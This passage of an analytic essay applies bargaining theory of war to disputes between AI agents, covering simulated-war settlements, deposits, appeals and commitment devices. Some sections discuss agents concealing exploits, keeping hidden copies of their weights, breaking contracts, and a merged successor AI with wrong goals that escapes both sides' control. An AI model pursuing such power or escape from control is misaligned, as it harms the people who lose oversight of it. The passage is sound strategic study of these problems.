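The two sides could also accept the result of a single simulated war. If the simulator gives A a 70% chance of winning, one run is a lottery with those odds, and it can also produce endings between victory and defeat. A single run takes far less computing than 10,000 runs and reveals less about each side's strength. But the two sides should jointly draw the starting number for the simulator's random events. If B could choose the number, it would need to try only about three on average to find one that made it win.

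Averaging many runs gives an estimate of the odds, which the sides can use to set a guaranteed division. This suits agents that dislike risk, and it makes the verdict easier to check. If A loses a single run, it can't tell whether it was unlucky or the simulator was biased. If A expected to win 70% of the time but wins only 40% of 1,000 runs, that is strong evidence that A's estimate and the simulator's model differ, though it doesn't show which is right.

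The sides could also choose something between a single run and a fixed division. For example, they could divide the prize into ten equal parts and run a separate simulated war for each. A would still get 0.70 of the prize on average, though its share would typically differ from that by about 0.14. B would get nothing only about 3% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run. With more parts, and a run for each, A's share would tend to get closer to 0.70.

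### Whether strength is a fair basis

Powell compares a costless lottery to binding arbitration, which the parties to a contract dispute will prefer to a lawsuit if it gives them roughly the same chance of winning at lower cost. The comparison is a good argument for both sides to accept a division based on the odds, but a weaker argument that the division is fair, because a court is supposed to favour the side with the better legal case, while a war favours the stronger side.

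Nash's first condition has a similar weakness when the alternative to a deal is violence. It requires a fair deal to give each side at least what it could get by fighting. Someone who gives a robber half the money in their wallet may end up better off than by fighting, but few people would call that a fair division.

The choice of fallback can matter more than the bargaining rule. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives A half the prize. If they would go to war, it gives A 0.725 of it. If B owns the whole prize and would keep it without a deal, A gets nothing. Although a simulator can estimate the outcome of a war, it can't show that war is the right fallback.

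Insisting on a fairer starting point may leave the weaker side worse off. If B demanded an equal split, A would fight, and B could expect only 0.15. But fairness can still guide the choice within the bargaining range. A will accept anything above 0.60, so B could get almost 0.40 if the rules gave it nearly all of the saving from not fighting. Such rules would also weaken the incentive to arm, but the sides would have to agree on them before either knew the odds.

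## When a side disputes the verdict

After the simulation produces a verdict, the side that does worse has to decide whether to comply. If nobody can force it to, it will compare its share under the verdict with what it expects to get from a fight.

Suppose the verdict gives A a share v, leaving B with 1 − v. B believes that A would win a war with probability q, and B would lose cB by fighting. War is then worth 1 − q − cB to B, so B complies if 1 − v is at least that much, which simplifies to v − q ≤ cB. B therefore complies even if it thinks the verdict overrates A, as long as the excess is no more than B would lose by fighting.

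Let v be 0.6 and cB be 0.1. If B puts A's chance of winning at 0.55, it expects 0.35 from a war and gets 0.40 by complying, so it complies. If B puts A's chance at 0.4, it expects 0.50 from a war, so it fights.

Likewise, A complies when r − v ≤ cA, where r is A's own estimate of its chance of winning. If cA is also 0.1, A will accept a verdict of 0.6 unless it puts its chance above 0.7.

Together, the two conditions mean that if both sides know the true odds, the verdict can be too high by up to cB or too low by up to cA before anyone fights. In the running example, that allows any verdict in the bargaining range, from 0.60 to 0.85. If war did twice as much damage, any verdict from 0.50 to 1.00 would work. If it did a tenth as much, the verdict would have to be between 0.69 and 0.715. The less damage war would do to the two sides, the more accurate the simulator must be for them to settle.

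Disagreement between the sides reduces this margin. If A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.55, only verdicts from 0.60 to 0.70 satisfy both. As in ordinary bargaining, no verdict satisfies both once their estimates are more than 0.25 apart, unless the verdict changes one side's estimate.

### When the dissenter should change its mind

The verdict is itself evidence, so if B puts A's chance at 0.4 and the simulator's estimate is 0.6, B should probably settle on a figure in between. With cB at 0.1, B will comply if its new estimate is at least 0.5, so it only has to move halfway to the simulator's estimate.

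If the simulator had all of B's information as well as A's secrets, B has little reason to trust its own estimate over the verdict. But if B left an exploit out of its declaration, B has information the simulator lacked. B may also think the model is bad, though it should have objected when the two sides chose it.

A theorem suggests that rational agents should never be left in open disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same prior (the probabilities they assign before receiving any private information) and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

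The following example is adapted from *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005). There are six equally likely situations, and A would win a war only in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A knows from its intelligence that the situation is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at one half. B knows from its own intelligence that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at one third.

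Now A announces its estimate. B knows what kind of intelligence A collects, and knows that in situation 5, A could not have ruled out 3 and 4 and would have estimated its chance at zero. B can therefore rule out 5 without seeing any of A's evidence, and it changes its own estimate to one half.

Sharing evidence doesn't always bring the two sides' estimates together straight away. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, A knows the situation is 2, 5 or 6 and B knows it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance at one third. If both then learn that it isn't 3, A's estimate stays the same and B's rises to one half. Publishing the simulator's records could likewise move two honest sides' estimates apart before bringing them together.

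Aumann's result also depends on each side knowing the other's real estimate. A losing side has a reason to say it puts the winner's chance at 0.4 when it believes 0.55, so the winner can't simply trust the announcement. A side's actions may be more informative, but political scientists disagree about how much.

### Whether two rational sides can both choose war

A common explanation of war is mutual optimism, meaning that both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that rational states can't go to war for this reason, using a dice example. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private, then decide whether to bet on having the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, in which case each pays a small fee.

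Neither player should ever bet. Suppose Bob bets only on a 4, 5 or 6, as seems sensible at first. Then Alice can't win with a 4, so she should bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is no longer good enough for either of them. That leaves only a 6, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that the two sides share a prior, that war is public when it happens, and that either side can choose a settlement instead. Across all the situations in which the sides would fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under the settlement. Since fighting also does damage, they can't both be right to expect more from war than from the settlement. The result still holds with some kinds of irrationality, such as leaders ignoring bad news, but it can fail if the sides have different priors.

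In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can choose a settlement alone, because it lets one side impose peace on another that would rather fight. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If a settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, B prefers war, but in Fey and Ramsay's model A can choose the settlement and B must accept it.

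They add that willingness to fight is harder to interpret than willingness to bet. Someone with a bad number has no reason to offer a bet, but a weak state has a reason to look ready for war, because its rival may concede something. Even an informative refusal may not reveal enough to prevent a war. Suppose A thinks B's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, with probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A's best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A can rule out the weakest type but still gives the strongest only a 48% probability. Given a second chance, A would offer 0.40, and the strongest B would still go to war.

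*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) maintains that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. Part of this dispute is about which wars count as wars of mutual optimism. For a simulation settlement without an enforcer, Slantchev and Tarar's objection seems decisive, because B can reject the verdict by attacking. B's optimism alone may be enough to cause a war. If the verdict gives A a 0.6 chance of winning and A believes exactly that, but B puts A's chance at 0.4, A would be content with its share and B would still attack.

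Fey and Ramsay's argument supports giving the sides a last chance to talk. Suppose B puts A's chance at 0.45 and rejects the verdict of 0.6. B would accept a share of 0.55 for A, and A would prefer that to fighting for an expected 0.50. But if A is known to make such offers, a B that puts A's chance at 0.55 and would otherwise have complied will also reject the verdict in order to get one.

### Rivals with different models of war

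All these arguments are weaker if the two sides start from different priors. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model two nations that start with different beliefs about who would win a war fought to the finish. They find that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. This makes sense if fighting gradually brings the two sides' beliefs together.

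For example, suppose A's model of war gives A a 0.7 chance of winning, B's model gives A a 0.4 chance, and B is 99% sure of its own model. The verdict is 0.6 and B would lose 0.1 by fighting, so B will comply once its estimate of A's chance reaches 0.5. For that, B must put at least a third of its confidence in A's model. If each test result is twice as likely under A's model as under B's, B needs six such results in a row to become that confident. If B gave A's model no chance of being right, no number of results would be enough. The example assumes that the two sides agree on what each result means.

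Fey and Ramsay (2005) object that blaming war on different priors explains very little, and compare it to saying that nations fight because they like to. They argue that differences in education, experience and advice are really differences in information, which a model with a common prior can include. Smith and Stam replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006) that their own approach is a useful way to study how rational rivals might settle such disagreements through war.

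For AI agents, whether sharing information would end the disagreement matters more than which side has the better theory. Agents trained separately may weigh the same simulation records differently, and neither may be able to trace the difference to a fact it could share. They would do better to look for tests where their models predict very different results. One result that was 50 times as likely under A's model as under B's would do more to persuade B than five of the weaker results.

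### Losers who believe the forecast

A lottery creates a harder problem, because the loser may fight even if it agrees with the simulator. In the running example, both sides accept that A would win a war with probability 0.7. They hold a lottery with those odds, and B loses. The verdict gives A everything, so v is 1 while q is still 0.7. The gap of 0.3 is larger than the 0.15 B would lose by fighting, so B fights. If A had lost the draw, it would have fought too, for an expected 0.60 instead of nothing.

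If the loser will fight whoever wins the draw, the lottery always ends in war, and both sides can foresee that it is worth no more than going to war at the start. The loser will comply only if its chance of winning a war does not outweigh what it would lose by fighting.

This is why Powell regards indivisibility as a commitment problem. The two sides can always find a lottery they prefer to war, but they may have no way to make the loser accept the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can still go to court or ignore the ruling.

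Powell also cautions that better information doesn't always make peace more likely. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British officials were unsure how far Hitler meant to go. They became more certain, especially after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, that he wanted more than Britain would concede. On Powell's account, the two countries would have fought even if each had known everything about the other.

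### Deposits

Deposits held by a third party could deter a loser from fighting, as well as a side from quitting before the verdict is complete. Each side's deposit must be worth at least what that side would gain by fighting instead of complying. This table uses the losses from fighting in the running example.

| Result | Loser's value from complying | Loser's value from fighting | Smallest deposit |
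| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gets 0.70, and B agrees with the forecast | 0.30 | 0.15 | None |
| A gets 0.70, but B puts A's chance at 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| B loses a lottery | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A loses a lottery | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row shows a practical limit, since A may not own anything else worth 60% of the prize. The deposit must also be out of reach of both sides during a war, or the winner could seize it.

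Deposits, like the cut connection, give each side a reason to make the other look guilty. If A receives B's deposit of 0.15 when B breaks the agreement, A should be willing to spend up to that much on provoking or faking a breach. The agreement could remove this reward by requiring the third party to destroy forfeited deposits. Either side could still delay the return of a deposit if its release required both signatures, so the third party should return it on a fixed date unless someone proves a breach.

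### Appeals and reruns

An appeal gives a side that doubts the verdict an alternative to fighting. To keep appeals from reopening the whole dispute, the two sides could list the permitted grounds in advance, such as running the wrong version of the program, using a file that doesn't match its hash, or making an arithmetic error. A reviewer can check each of these without deciding whether the model of war is realistic.

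Any large simulator will contain mistakes, and the loser will look only for those that hurt it. Suppose B loses, and the simulator made ten errors that each moved the verdict by 0.01, five in A's favour and five in B's, so that they cancel out. If B appeals against the five that favoured A and nobody looks for the others, correcting them makes the verdict wrong by 0.05 in B's favour. An appeal should therefore trigger a search for errors on both sides. If B has the prize, it can also appeal to keep it for longer, so the third party should hold the prize until the appeal is over, and B should pay for an appeal that fails.

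A rerun would let the sides use evidence that appeared after the first simulation. But an average of 100 simulated wars is typically off by about 0.05, so a side that could demand a rerun whenever it had been unlucky would gain about 0.02 of the prize on average, even without new evidence. Using the same random numbers in both simulations would remove most of this advantage.

Stopping a side from holding evidence back is harder. B might keep a weapon secret in case of war, and declare it only if the verdict is bad. The rules could bar B from adding anything it already had when it made its first declaration, but B would then have to prove that it didn't have the weapon at that time. It couldn't prove this with a dated hash or anything similar, because a hash can only show that B had a file on a certain day.

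Reruns can also make it risky to accept a verdict. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* shows that when bargainers can't commit to leaving their offers unchanged, a side that accepts a proposal may reveal that it would have accepted a worse one. If B quickly agrees to a verdict of 0.6, A learns that B would probably concede a little more and may look for an excuse to rerun the simulation. The agreement should therefore set a date after which nobody can ask for a rerun.

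### Payment in stages

The loser could also hand over the winner's share in instalments, so that neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. Suppose B holds the whole prize and has to give A 0.6 of it in six equal instalments. A agrees that its chance of winning a fight is 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A can expect 0.5 from a fight. After five instalments A already has 0.5. It gains nothing by fighting over the last one, so B can keep it.

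A deposit of 0.12 would prevent this, but only if the third party held all of it until the end. If B puts A's chance of winning at 0.4, it would gain 0.1 by fighting for the whole prize at any stage. If the third party returned 0.02 of the deposit after each payment, only 0.08 would be left after two payments, so B would stop paying and fight. Instalments also give B several chances to threaten to stop paying unless A accepts less.

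### Binding commitments

The most direct remedy is to have the program that holds the prize transfer it as soon as the verdict arrives. Neither side then has to be willing to comply at that moment, as both would in a lottery.

This moves the opportunities for manipulation earlier. A side that can no longer withhold the prize has more reason to tamper with the inputs, the simulator or the program that holds the prize. Each side may also rush to be the first to commit to rules that favour it. And if the simulator makes an obvious mistake, the program will carry out the verdict anyway. The two sides could add an emergency stop, but whoever controlled it could block any verdict they disliked. Requiring both sides' consent to stop the program would prevent this, but a side that had gained from the mistake would refuse.

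The program can enforce the result only through what it controls. It could hand a computing cluster to A as soon as B lost, but if B still had its weapons, B could attack the cluster or try to take it back. To make the lottery binding, the program would also have to control enough of B's weapons to make an attack worth less to B than accepting the loss.

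## Keeping a settlement when the balance of power moves

A settlement that both sides comply with today can break down if one of them later becomes much stronger, even if the simulated odds were accurate when they signed. A side that expects to become weaker may therefore prefer to attack before its position gets worse.

### A rival that is growing stronger

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Both value the later prize as much as the earlier one, each loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize for good. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, so fighting then is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. The simulator estimates these odds correctly, and the two sides agree to split the prize 80–20 in both periods. This is worth 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war.

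Now suppose B is growing, and A's chance will fall to 0.2 by the second period. B could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting over the second prize, so it won't settle for 0.2. A could expect only 0.1 from that fight, so B doesn't need to offer it more than 0.1. Even if B gave up the whole first prize to make up for this, peace would be worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks at once, which is worth 1.5.

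A would keep the peace if it expected its chance of winning to fall no lower than 0.6, since at 0.6 peace is also worth 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. Making war a little more destructive wouldn't change this threshold, because A would lose more by fighting now but would also have to accept a worse offer later. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) sets out a two-period model of this kind. Without discounting, war occurs in that model if the rising side's chance of winning more than doubles.

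In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had an incentive to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, though it probably made Germany more willing to risk one.

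Under Powell's more general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. B can secure 0.3 now and 0.7 later, a rise of 0.4, while avoiding war saves only 0.2. In Powell's version the declining side makes the offers, so A could get 0.3 in the second period, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A could also get this 0.3 by committing now to fight later unless it received that much. An AI agent that can show its code might be able to make such a commitment, but it wouldn't help A here, because peace would still be worth only 1.3 to A.

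A might be content after seeing a forecast of today's fight, but might attack if it also saw a forecast of next year's. The sides should therefore have a way to bind B before they forecast later fights.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example assumes that it does, by letting the winner keep the prize for good. If A won only the first prize and B kept growing, attacking would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, less than A could get from peace. An agent with hidden copies of itself might likewise recover from defeat, so a declining rival would have less reason to attack it.

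### Transfers that make the winner stronger

A settlement can itself shift the balance of power if what changes hands is useful in a fight. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns were reluctant largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Both sides may have wanted to avoid the war that followed.

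AI chips raise the same problem. Suppose A and B both want a computing cluster whose use is worth 1 in each of two periods, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over it. Fighting is worth 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B, where 0.1 is what B loses by fighting. If B lets A have 60% of the cluster and the odds stay the same, B gets 0.4 now and at least 0.3 later, so it can accept. But if the extra chips raise A's chance to 0.9, B may get nothing in the second period. Its total would then be only 0.4, so it would rather fight than hand over the chips.

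*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division affects their odds of winning a war in the next round. If the odds change smoothly as territory changes hands, the states never fight, because the side making demands can always find one small enough for the other to accept. War becomes possible when a small transfer makes the odds jump, as when a state gains a foothold across a river or mountain range. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a transfer of just enough chips to train a much stronger model.

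Even if the agents never fight, the weaker side can lose everything through repeated settlements. Suppose two agents rerun the simulation every year and divide their chips in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Equal numbers of chips give equal odds, and each extra percentage point of chips adds 1.5 points to a side's chance of winning. A side that starts with 60% of the chips will have 65% after one year, then 72.5%, then about 84%, and then all of them. If each extra point adds only half a point, the larger share falls from 60% to 55%, then 52.5%, and keeps moving toward half. Fearon finds the same contrast between large and small effects. When small changes in resources have a large effect on the odds, a series of concessions nearly or completely eliminates the weaker state.

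### How quickly AI capabilities change

The balance of power between two agents is unlikely to shift if they settle their dispute in an afternoon, but it could shift during an agreement that has to last for months, because a developer could upgrade one agent and not the other.

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

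These figures could overstate how unstable the balance of power is. A lead on benchmarks isn't military power, and the leads are often tiny. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, each with an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide. A change of leader by such a small margin would barely affect the odds of a war. The lead also didn't pass between rival states. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

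The steady rise in scores across the whole field may matter more. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An agent that went seven months without an upgrade would fall about eight points behind, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Nobody knows how much eight points would change the odds in a fight.

Evidence on software flaws is closer to what a simulator would need. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, said could find such flaws by itself. Attackers may be able to exploit each flaw until someone fixes it, so a simulation based on the flaws known in May could have been badly out of date by July.

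Goldstein expects large shifts in power between AI systems and humans, partly because steady increases in data and computing power can suddenly produce new abilities. Such a jump could have the same effect as Fearon's river crossing. Two AI agents built on the same model would be less exposed to this risk if both got each upgrade at the same time.

### Ways to bind the side that grows

An enforcement device has to keep working after one side becomes stronger. It also has to be safe to set up, because a side that gives up its weapons or chips first may be vulnerable until the other does the same.

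| Device | What it can bind | Who can disable it | When setting it up is risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instalments | The next payment | The payer, once it is strong enough to refuse | When one payment makes the odds jump |
| Limits on growth | Known sources of strength, such as chips | A side with hidden chips or better algorithms | After the rising side cuts back but before it gets its share |
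| Shares indexed to strength | The rule for dividing the prize | Either side, by rejecting the new verdict | Before each new simulation, when both sides have a reason to arm |
| Joint custody of weights or weapons | The copies in custody | A side that kept a secret copy | When only one side has handed its copies over |
| Self-executing contract | Whatever the program controls | Anyone who finds a flaw in it or controls its hardware | When the assets go in before the program has faced a serious attack |
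| Jointly built successor | Everything the two sides hand over to it | Anyone who sabotages its training | When it becomes stronger than either side |

Instalments work best here if A gets most of its share early. Under the 80–20 agreement, B would gain 0.5 by fighting in the second period, so deterring it would take a deposit of at least 0.5. If A instead gets all of the first prize and half of the second, it receives 1.5, just enough to keep it from attacking. B would then gain only 0.2 by fighting, so a deposit of 0.2 would be enough. Whoever holds the deposit must be able to keep it from B even after B has grown stronger.

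B may also gain by limiting its own growth. If it grew only until its chance of winning reached 0.4, it could give A the first prize, split the second equally and get 0.5, more than the 0.3 it can expect from a preventive war. Chadefaux shows that in a basic model where the sides can bargain over the sources of their power, they never fight, however large the expected shift. His examples of such bargaining include demilitarised zones and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Restraint doesn't always prevent war. On 30 July 1914 France ordered its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border, but the two countries were at war within days.

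Chadefaux adds that third parties, domestic politics and the many uses of a resource can make these deals require too great a sacrifice. An agent that gave up chips, for example, would also lose the income they earn and might be left weak against a third agent. A limit on chips also does not stop an agent from gaining power through better algorithms.

Indexing the shares to strength removes B's reason to break the agreement, but it doesn't satisfy A. If the division went from 80–20 to 20–80, A would get 1.0 over the two periods and would still prefer to attack. Even if A got the whole first prize, it would get only 1.2 in total. Indexing is better suited to small shifts in strength.

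Under joint custody, each side might hold half of the key needed to use a weapon or run a model. This prevents either side from acting alone, but it also lets either block a legitimate use. Model weights are especially hard to control because they are easy to copy, and a side can't readily prove that it has deleted every copy. Joint custody also doesn't cover a stronger model that B trains later.

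A self-executing contract has a similar weakness. Because the contract is software, an agent that gets better at finding software flaws also gets better at breaking it. A contract that nobody could break when the sides signed it might be easy to break a year later.

The most complete solution is the "values handshake", which merges both sides into a single successor. With an 80–20 mix and no waste, this would be worth about 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B. B's expected growth would no longer matter, because no separate B would remain to use it. Chadefaux mentions a milder precedent, the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members pooled resources that could have shifted the balance between them.

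The two sides could train the successor on machines that both can watch, test it separately, and then hand over weapons and chips in small, matching steps. Either side could withdraw until late in the process, but at some point the successor would become stronger than both. If one side had hidden a bias in the training, or if the successor had learned the wrong goals, neither side could take back control. Copies that either side kept in reserve would provide some insurance, but they could also restart the conflict.

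### Whether advanced AI makes commitment easier

People who expect AI to end this kind of conflict rely on arrangements like these. They think political leaders may gradually come to trust such arrangements as AI systems take over more of their countries' armed forces and economies. They also think higher stakes would put more pressure on everyone to negotiate.

The opposing worry is that the first developer of vastly superhuman AI could gain a lead so large that nobody could hold it to earlier promises. Its rivals might accept its success if it could guarantee that it would share the benefits. Without that guarantee, they have the same reason as A to attack early.

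Much depends on whether the devices are ready before the balance shifts. Suppose B gives A the first prize and promises that by the second period a device will guarantee A 0.8 of the second prize. If the device isn't ready, A will get only 0.1. Waiting is better for A than attacking only if A thinks the device has at least a 57% chance of being ready. B has a reason to delay the device, because B gets 0.9 of the second prize without it and 0.2 with it. A should therefore insist on seeing progress before its advantage disappears. On present evidence, the pessimists have the better case for the near future, since capabilities are moving quickly and most of these devices are still proposals.

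A device that did work could create a different problem by making the distribution of power at signing permanent. In the example, A would keep 80% of the prize even though B would soon have been four times as likely to win a war. People with no power when the deal was made might get nothing. If the agents were loyal to a few leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could divide everything among themselves, and bad goals could become permanent too.

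Letting the parties review the terms later can be a safeguard, provided the review doesn't let B use its new strength, which would give A a reason for a preventive attack again. If A had received all of the first prize, a review could safely reduce its share of the second from 0.8 to 0.5. If A expected to get less than 0.5, it would rather fight at the start.
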